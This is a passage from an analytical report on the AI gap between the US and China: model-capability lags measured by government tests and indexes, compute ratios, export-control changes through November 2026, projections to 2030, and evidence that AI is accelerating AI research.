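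Other reports also show the percentage gap shrinking. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, which put the Chinese shortfall at 10 to 15 per cent on average over the year before May 2026, 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure continues the trend in Bloomberg's figures.

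Percentage gaps tend to shrink as models improve, even if the follower isn't catching up. Suppose the leader solves 80 per cent of a test's tasks and the follower solves 60 per cent, or a quarter fewer. Later they solve 96 and 92 per cent. The follower now solves only about 4 per cent fewer tasks than the leader, but it still fails twice as often.

### Government tests of DeepSeek and GLM

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI's method resembles Epoch's but is simpler. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ)). CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and gave equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning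 and mathematics.

CAISI scores models on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. The closest American match for DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

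The same model looks much closer on other tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, CAISI judged V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), DeepSeek conceded in its technical paper that V4 trailed the best models by three to six months. On hacking tasks, the UK AI Security Institute found it comparable to an American model that was five months older.

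CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, show why the choice of test matters. These figures are percentages from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that was not on general release.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition maths, public) | 98.6 | 100 | 99.5 |
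| GPQA Diamond (graduate science, public) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software, public) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser engine, public) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All three models get nearly everything right on the mathematics test, so it no longer distinguishes them. Averaging it with the other tests will make the gap look smaller. On PortBench, the American models score almost twice as high as GLM-5.2.

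PortBench is also private. With a public test, developers can train a model on similar tasks or let the questions get into the training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. We would expect this discrepancy if Z.ai had tuned its model to public tests, but it doesn't prove that Z.ai did. ExploitBench is public and still shows a wide gap, so a test's difficulty may matter as much as its secrecy.

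CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 of December 2025 overall, a lag of six months, and with Opus 4.6 of February 2026 in hacking, a lag of four months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 performed like models released four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The institute treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but they suggest that Chinese models are further behind on long tasks than on short ones.

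CAISI is an American agency, so it may have reasons to find an American lead, and outsiders can't check a private test. But it chose its benchmarks in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond, which makes a rigged or faulty setup less likely. The shortage of tests is a bigger weakness, because a trend based on one or two models a season is easy to misread. A former State Department official writing in Just Security calls US testing of Chinese models slow and sporadic, and recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release but the results sat unpublished for months.

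### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building web pages). Counterpoint Research (2026) gave the ratings as 1,679 for K3 and 1,631 for Fable 5, so by the same formula people would prefer K3's pages to Fable 5's about 57 per cent of the time.

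Commentators disagreed about how much the gap had shrunk. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had fallen from six to eight months to weeks, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* The newsletter Interconnects put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine.

Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, none tested hacking, biology or chemistry, and none was a serious mathematics test. The results support the claim that K3 coded about as well as the best American models, but they don't show that it was as good overall.

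The same analyst calculated K3's lag on two indexes. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Agent work and short coding tasks make up 58 per cent of that index. An early estimate of K3's ECI score was 155.5, between the scores of two American models from February and March, which makes the lag 4.4 to 5.3 months. In advanced mathematics, K3 was still behind a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.

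The two indexes even show different trends. If we extend each country's trend line, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI. The ECI is the better guide to overall ability because it accounts for how hard each test is. The Artificial Analysis index is closer to a measure of everyday usefulness, so a government worried about lost sales might reasonably care more about that index.

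A week after the announcement, the British and American institutes published a joint test of K3's hacking ability. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

- In the simulated network attack, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average. The best American models averaged 28.5.
- It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable models did so in six or seven of ten.
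- On ExploitBench it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks. The best models did so in 20 on average.
- It did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests.

The institutes did not estimate the lag in months, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking score relies on ExploitBench alone. Still, K3 was clearly behind on these difficult tasks, which Moonshot had left out of its own list. The evidence is consistent with K3 being at the frontier in some kinds of coding and four to six months behind in general.

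### Models that outsiders can't test

All these measures cover only models that testers can access, and a laboratory may have a better one that it hasn't released. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but gave only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. UK AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

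Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos since 24 February, according to scaling01, although perhaps not the same version. On 9 June the public got Fable 5, which has a similar estimated ECI score (about 160, compared with about 161 for Mythos Preview). So for up to three and a half months, rankings of public models understated the American frontier.

The usual lag measures how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now, so Mythos does not change it. K3 matches American models from February and March whether or not Mythos exists. A forward-looking gap measures how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Based on the Chinese trend line, scaling01 expects a Chinese model to match Mythos in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced it, with a margin of error from about nine to fourteen months. A projection from Moonshot's own faster trend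 gives between eight and nine months.

The backward-looking lag and the forward-looking gap are equal when both countries advance at the same steady rate. They differ when the leader has just made a jump, as in spring 2026, when the lag was about five months and the forward-looking gap was nine to eleven. The forward-looking gap is closer to what a government considering a freeze needs to know, but it is a forecast that depends on whether the follower can keep up its pace.

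Chinese labs may have unreleased models too. American companies probably hold theirs back for longer because they do more safety testing, and scaling01 thinks this could add another month to the lead. In July, scaling01 guessed that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and that releasing them would have ended the talk of China catching up. Both models were out by the autumn, but nobody outside the companies knows how large the hidden lead was in July or how large it is now.

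### Where the lag stood in late 2026

The measures that give months mostly show a narrower lag in mid-2026 than before.

| Measure | Earlier lag | Lag in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, China against the US | about 8 months (end of 2025) | 4.4–5.3 months (Kimi K3, July) |
| CAISI, five fields, later four | about 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026) | about 6 months (GLM-5.2, June) |
| UK AISI, hacking, open against closed models | 6–10 months (most of 2025) | 4–7 months (models of April and June) |
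| Edwards and Emberson, ECI, open against closed models | 3 months (analysis of October 2025) | 4 months (January to May) |

The exception is the comparison of open with closed models by Edwards and Emberson, but it ends before GLM-5.2 and K3 came out.

The American frontier has moved again since July. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If K3's July estimate still holds, K3 was 6.5 points behind the best of these models when it came out (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 10.5 points behind by the autumn (GPT-6 Astra).

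The calendar lag in early December was at most nine months, because American models passed K3's level in early March. It was shorter if any newer Chinese model is better than K3. One candidate is GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November and describes as a match for models three or four times its size.

News reports from late November also suggest that the lag is widening. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November target for releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. The release could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow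 from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad, which a US rule of 19 November restricts. These accounts come from anonymous sources, and the longer delays are predictions.

The calendar lag narrowed from about eight months at the end of 2025 to four to six months in mid-2026, on both the ECI and CAISI's tests. It has probably widened since July, to at most nine months on the ECI. Since 2023 it has ranged from four to fourteen months, with no steady trend after it fell from its 2024 peak. The percentage gap in scores kept shrinking until at least October. The lead can therefore grow on one measure while shrinking on another.

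### When a reported change isn't real

Release timing causes many false trends. A calendar lag is shortest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows by a month every month until the next one. In May 2026, after the DeepSeek test, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cited CAISI's results as a sign that Chinese models were losing ground. Eleven weeks later, Axios reported that China had erased the lead. A change is more convincing if it appears in a yearly average, or between two dates that each fall just after a major Chinese release.

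Many reported changes are also smaller than the margin of error. The 90 per cent range for K3's ECI score is 153.9 to 158.2, and the frontier takes nearly four months to rise by that much. A shift of a month or two in the lag, such as CAISI's drop from eight months to six, could be partly noise.

Scores can also change while the models stay the same. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new way of calculating the index, and revisions like this can change the measured lag substantially. In Epoch's data for December 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was 1.5 points below o3. Because Epoch treats scores within one point as equal, raising Qwen3-Max's score by half a point would have put it level with o3 and shortened the lag immediately. The uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max's score was more than 13 points wide.

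It also helps to check that both figures measure the same thing. An earlier estimate may cover overall ability while a later one covers only hacking, or one may compare American with Chinese models while the other compares open with closed models. CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, but its assessment of GLM-5.2 has no results for abstract reasoning, a field where DeepSeek's model had done badly.

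Finally, the lag between public models can shrink because American companies have started holding their models back for longer. If they delay releases for safety testing while Chinese companies release theirs immediately, public rankings will show China catching up even if the gap between the companies' best internal models hasn't changed.

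## How to measure and project the gap in computing power

The US lead in computing power is a better guide than its lead in models to who will be able to train the strongest models in 2028. A single release can change the model lead by months, but the compute lead changes more slowly because chips and data centres take years to plan and build. Estimates for late 2026 put America's computing power at about six to nine times China's, and much of the spread comes from differences in which computing power analysts count as Chinese.

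### From chips to a ratio

Analysts count chips using company accounts, customs records and production data. They then convert the count to a common unit, because a new chip can do many times the work of an old one. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number an H100 can perform. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

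Converting chip counts to H100-equivalents makes the gap look much larger. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce 1.5 million, a ratio of about four to one. In H100-equivalents, Nvidia's chips would come to 23 million and Huawei's to 880,000, a ratio of 26 to one.

The unit measures rated speed and leaves out memory and software, which also matter in practice. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it couldn't complete the run even after Huawei sent engineers to help. But Huawei's chips compare better on memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory), which often limits how fast a chip can generate answers for users. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei would produce about 1 per cent of Nvidia's processing power in 2028 but 3.2 per cent of its bandwidth.

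The last step is to assign the chips to countries, by location or by owner. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses location. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, which gives the ratio of "about seven to one". By number of chips, China's share would be about 18 per cent, according to Yam News (2026), but many of its chips are weaker models.

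The higher figure, an American advantage of about nine to one, comes from Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026). A count by owner gives a similar result. At the end of 2025, publicly alleged smuggling came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That implies China had bought legally or made about 1.2 million. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 for all smuggling brings the total to about 1.9 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that the main American cloud companies hold around 16 million, which is between eight and nine times as much.

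Counting by owner raises the ratio because American companies own many data centres abroad. A Microsoft data centre in Malaysia, for example, counts as American by owner but Malaysian by location. A more recent estimate should also be higher, because the 72 per cent is an average since 2022 and the United States took 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026.

Smuggling and renting make all these ratios uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for smuggled compute is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The low figure puts the ratio at the end of 2025 at almost eleven to one, and the high figure puts it under six to one. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much Chinese firms rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Counting the lower amount as Chinese instead of American cuts the ratio to about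 six to one. Counting the upper amount that way would put Chinese firms ahead, so it is better read as a ceiling than as an estimate.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the American installed base with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and its starting ratio is also about six to one. Location is the right measure for a freeze that covers data centres on each country's soil, but predictions of who can train the next model should count rented compute for whoever uses it.

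A national ratio is also a poor guide to the gap between individual companies. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory, where models are trained, has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. The gap between the two countries' largest data centres is wider. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI.

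### Why the gap has been widening

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, found that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. It cited a Goldman Sachs projection that the ratio would reach nine by 2027. Chinese companies have less to spend. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend so little on data centres mainly because they can't get the chips to put in them.

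American companies also buy better chips each year. Nvidia's B300 has almost seven times the rated performance of Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to lead by a factor of about 17.5 in 2027. Huawei doesn't plan to match Nvidia's late-2024 chip until late 2028.

Huawei is behind partly because its suppliers can't use the best chipmaking tools. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which China can't legally buy. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's chips, has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one the Taiwanese company TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chips.

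Huawei can make up some of the difference with bigger chips, but this lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. Defects are scattered across a silicon wafer, so a bigger chip is more likely to contain one. This is probably why Huawei shrank its two processor pieces from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres each for the Ascend 950.

In 2026 the tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It also expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips that year, of which only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

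China is expanding its memory production quickly, but this won't close the gap by itself. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei can get domestically in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, the compute Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory will rise from about 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplying these ratios gives a gap in compute production of about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028, if Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM.

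### Where the 4 per cent figure comes from

People who argue that the controls work often cite an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), for instance, uses both figures. They come from McGuire's analysis and are based on deliberately aggressive assumptions that Huawei will make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. His median case assumes half as many.

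| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, aggressive case | 4% | 2% | – |
| McGuire, median case | under 3% | 1% | – |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | under 4% | – | – |
| Epoch AI, Chinese-made HBM only | about 0.5% | about 1% | about 1% |

The 4 per cent figure has held up well. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate is 3.8 per cent, although it assumes 1.5 million chips, fewer than in McGuire's aggressive case. Even at the extremes of its uncertainty range, Huawei's share reaches only 6 per cent.

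The gap between the two countries differs from this production ratio of 26 to one, which is about three times the ratio of installed compute because China also uses foreign chips. The production ratio also leaves out other chipmakers in both countries. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which is more than twice what Huawei is likely to produce all year.

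### How China gets more compute

Legal chip sales have been one source of China's computing power. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the American rules, and China imported almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the US government began to require licences in April 2025. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to allow sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. But in spring 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that shipments had stalled while Beijing promoted Chinese chips.

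Smuggling has probably supplied more. Between 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz treats the difference as a sign of smuggling. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, which is enough power for at least a million H100s. Their total is well above Epoch AI's median, though it covers a later date.

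Nanos and colleagues note that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. But China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so legal goods that pass through a third country also produce a mismatch. Prices are stronger evidence, because servers that arrived through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than an ordinary server.

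Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. This was generally legal until November 2026, and no chip had to cross the Chinese border.

China has a large advantage in electricity, but it doesn't help much while chips are short. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added, according to Chhabra's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). It also keeps 80 to 100 per cent more capacity than it needs, compared with about 15 per cent on American regional grids. Cheap power lets Huawei link many weak chips into one large system. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses nearly four times as much electricity as Nvidia's comparable system. If Chinese chip production grows rapidly, a lack of power is unlikely to limit it, whereas American companies may run short of power before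 they run short of chips.

### The export rules in December 2026

The main changes so far have gone in both directions:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US bans sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 or better, and restricts chip-making tools |
| October 2023 | The Commerce Department tightens the chip rules |
| December 2024 | Controls extend to high-bandwidth memory |
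| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | Sales of the H20 to China require a licence |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The US lifts the H20 restriction, and China then limits H20 imports itself |
| December 2025 | The US agrees to allow H200 sales to China |
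| 19 November 2026 | A new rule restricts remote access and shipments through third countries |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce blacklists the Singapore firm Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities |

The November rule is the most important change for the compute lead. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it, but BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

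- Anyone exporting advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equal to about 750 H100s, summed across linked sites.
- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence unless the buyer is American.
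- Foreign chip factories have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a Chinese designer falls outside the controls.
- Most of the Diffusion Rule is now formally gone.

The rule is already in force, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it. Nanos and colleagues cite press reports that Nvidia reacted at once by telling its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. They also point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The government has not withdrawn its permission for H200 sales.

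### Three projections to 2030

To project the ratio, we need to add each side's new chips to what it already has:

Future ratio = (US compute now + US additions) / (Chinese compute now + Chinese additions)

Projections can easily go wrong by extending the wrong growth rate. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total installed compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, an American stock of 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 would reach 4.7 billion by 2030, or 47 times what Nvidia may produce in 2028. The compute sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI notes that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so faster growth in chip production would require dramatic economic changes.

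The projections below use these assumptions, in millions of H100-equivalents:

- At the end of 2026 the United States has 40 and China has 4.5, which matches the nine-to-one estimate.
- The United States adds as much each year as Nvidia produces. That is about 50 in 2027 and 100 in 2028, based on Epoch AI's forecasts. (America doesn't get all of Nvidia's chips, but it also gets other companies' chips, and the two roughly cancel out.)
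- After 2028 American additions stay at 100 a year, a cautious assumption.
- Other Chinese chip designers together produce half as much as Huawei, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to get about 65 per cent of the main Chinese supplier's HBM by 2028.

**Controls hold.** China gets no new foreign chips. Huawei relies on Chinese-made memory and produces 1 per cent as much as Nvidia in 2027 and 2028, then doubles its output each year. China therefore adds 0.75 in 2027 and 1.5 in 2028. The ratio in 2028 is 190 / 6.75, or about 28.

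**Controls leak.** Chinese production is the same, but China also uses a tenth of Nvidia's output through licensed sales, smuggling and renting. These chips are subtracted from the American total. In McGuire's scenario, China would have received 3 million H200s in 2026, a similar share at about 9 per cent.

**Chinese production catches up.** This scenario assumes that China gets no new foreign chips, but its memory makers expand as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario. Huawei then produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If we take the middle of that range and add the other Chinese designers, total Chinese output has to grow from 1.2 million in 2026 to 22.5 million in 2030, or by a factor of about 2.1 each year.

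| US-to-China ratio at year end | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls hold | 9 | 28 | 25 |
| Controls leak | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Chinese production catches up | 9 | 16 | 9 |

Until 2028, the result depends mainly on how many foreign chips China can use. If leakage falls from a tenth of Nvidia's output to a twentieth, the 2028 ratio rises from 8 to about 13. Chinese production matters less in those years because it starts from a low base. By 2030 it matters almost as much as leakage, and if both happen, the ratio drops to about 4.

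If controls leak, the US can widen its lead by enforcing them better, but not by investing more. Even if Nvidia's output kept doubling after 2028, the 2030 ratio would be only about 8 with leaky controls, compared with about 50 if controls hold and 17 if Chinese production catches up. That is because a follower that gets a fixed share of the leader's chips grows along with the leader.

Rhodium Group's scenarios show smaller gaps but follow the same pattern. With strict enforcement, it expects the gap to double from 6 to 12 in 2027, then either rise to 17 by 2030 or fall to 5, depending on Chinese chip production. If Washington takes a more commercial approach and lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, the gap peaks at 7 in 2027 and falls to 5 or 3. These ratios are lower partly because Rhodium Group counts rented compute as Chinese from the start. It thinks the most likely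 outcome is a muddle between strict and commercial policy, which seems right given how often the rules have changed. The controls-hold case is best read as an upper limit, since the United States has never enforced its controls that well.

These ratios measure chips, not research speed, which rises less than proportionally with compute. A ratio of 28 would therefore not mean that American research was 28 times as fast.

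### Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance and that America would do better to keep the country dependent on American chips. If he is right, the controls widen the gap now and make the third projection more likely later.

Chinese chipmakers have gained at Nvidia's expense. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, because official Nvidia exports paused after the H20 restrictions. Forkast cites a Bernstein Research projection that domestic chipmakers' share of the Chinese market will rise from 17 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2027. It also reports that Huang said in May 2026 that Nvidia had "largely conceded" that market to Huawei.

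Nvidia's software is good partly because the best AI companies push it to its limits and expose its faults. Chinese laboratories that can't buy Nvidia's chips do the same for Huawei. Epoch AI thinks this could improve Huawei's chips faster than Huawei's published plans suggest, although Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

A rising share of the Chinese market is weak evidence of a stronger industry, though. Huawei's share rises when Nvidia's sales fall, even if Huawei makes no more chips than it otherwise would have. Total output is a better measure, and Huawei's is still below 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Bernstein also expects Chinese capacity to exceed Chinese demand by 2028, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures on memory. It may be true of processors alone, but a working AI chip also needs memory. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's advanced processor capacity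 would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck.

China was also trying to become self-sufficient before the controls. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip investment fund years earlier. Beijing's response on the H20 chip supports this. When Washington lifted its restriction in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports itself. McGuire reads that as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Whether or not he is right, the American offer to sell did not make China dependent. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that Beijing can reserve part of its market for Huawei whatever America sells, so American sales would do little to slow Huawei.

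The argument about self-reliance is stronger against controls on chips than against controls on tools and memory. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, but Huawei already can't make enough chips to meet demand, and bans on lithography machines and HBM limit how many it can make. On the current evidence, the controls will probably preserve the American lead until at least 2028. After that, the lead depends on how quickly Chinese companies learn to make their own memory and lithography machines, and the extra money and effort that the controls have encouraged could help them a great deal.

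## How fast a follower catches up, with and without a freeze

The United States has six to nine times as much computing power as China, but its best models were only four to six months ahead in mid-2026 and are at most nine months ahead now. More compute speeds up the leader's research, while the follower gains from diffusion, or copying the leader's advances. Diffusion is faster when the gap is wide, because there is more to copy. How long the United States could freeze AI development before China caught up depends on the balance between compute and diffusion.

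Any follower can catch up faster when the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls. Epoch AI finds that this requirement falls several-fold each year, perhaps tenfold or more. Suppose an American lab has 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese lab, and the Chinese lab doubles its compute every year and learns of better methods as soon as they exist. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the Chinese lab's effective compute grows sixfold a year, and it reaches the American lab's present level in ln 3.5 / ln 6 years, or about eight months. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, it needs about five months.

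Those figures are close to the measured lag, but the match is only rough support. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

### From compute to research speed

A laboratory with four times the chips can run four times the experiments, but it won't learn four times as fast. Some experiments duplicate others, and some have to wait for earlier results. A simple way to write this is:

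Research speed = constant × compute^ε

Gan assumes that ε is 1/2, so research speed grows with the square root of compute. A laboratory with 3.5 times the compute then works about 1.9 times as fast (√3.5). Parrack gives the same figure for a leading American laboratory compared with its Chinese counterpart. If each country pooled all its compute, a nine-to-one American lead would make American research three times as fast as Chinese research.

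Without diffusion, even the smaller advantage would steadily widen the lead, because a follower working at 1/1.9 of the leader's speed falls behind by 5.6 months every year. But the measured lag has moved between four and fourteen months since 2023 with no steady trend, so something must be helping the follower.

### Could automated research make compute count for more?

When AI systems do the research, chips run the researchers as well as the experiments, so ε could rise. A lab with 3.5 times the compute would work 2.6 times as fast at ε = 0.75 and 3.5 times as fast at ε = 1. The leader would also have better models doing the work. If each improvement made the next one come sooner, progress would compound.

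METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, looked for signs of this in Anthropic's confidential data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the main finding was that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

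Cotra then estimates how much AI must be helping the researchers:

1. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If overall progress doubles because of better algorithms alone, those improvements must be arriving more than twice as fast, so Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.
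3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up needed by now may be about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

By this estimate, a tenfold speed-up in labour has only doubled progress, so compute is still a serious constraint even at a company where AI does much of the work.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions suggest that Anthropic takes diffusion seriously.

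In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

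There is a more ordinary explanation for this than compounding. The pseudonymous gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and used chips it already had. The record fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Anthropic's loss kept falling during those years, and the fall sped up less clearly in 2026, as we would expect if OpenAI was partly making up lost ground.

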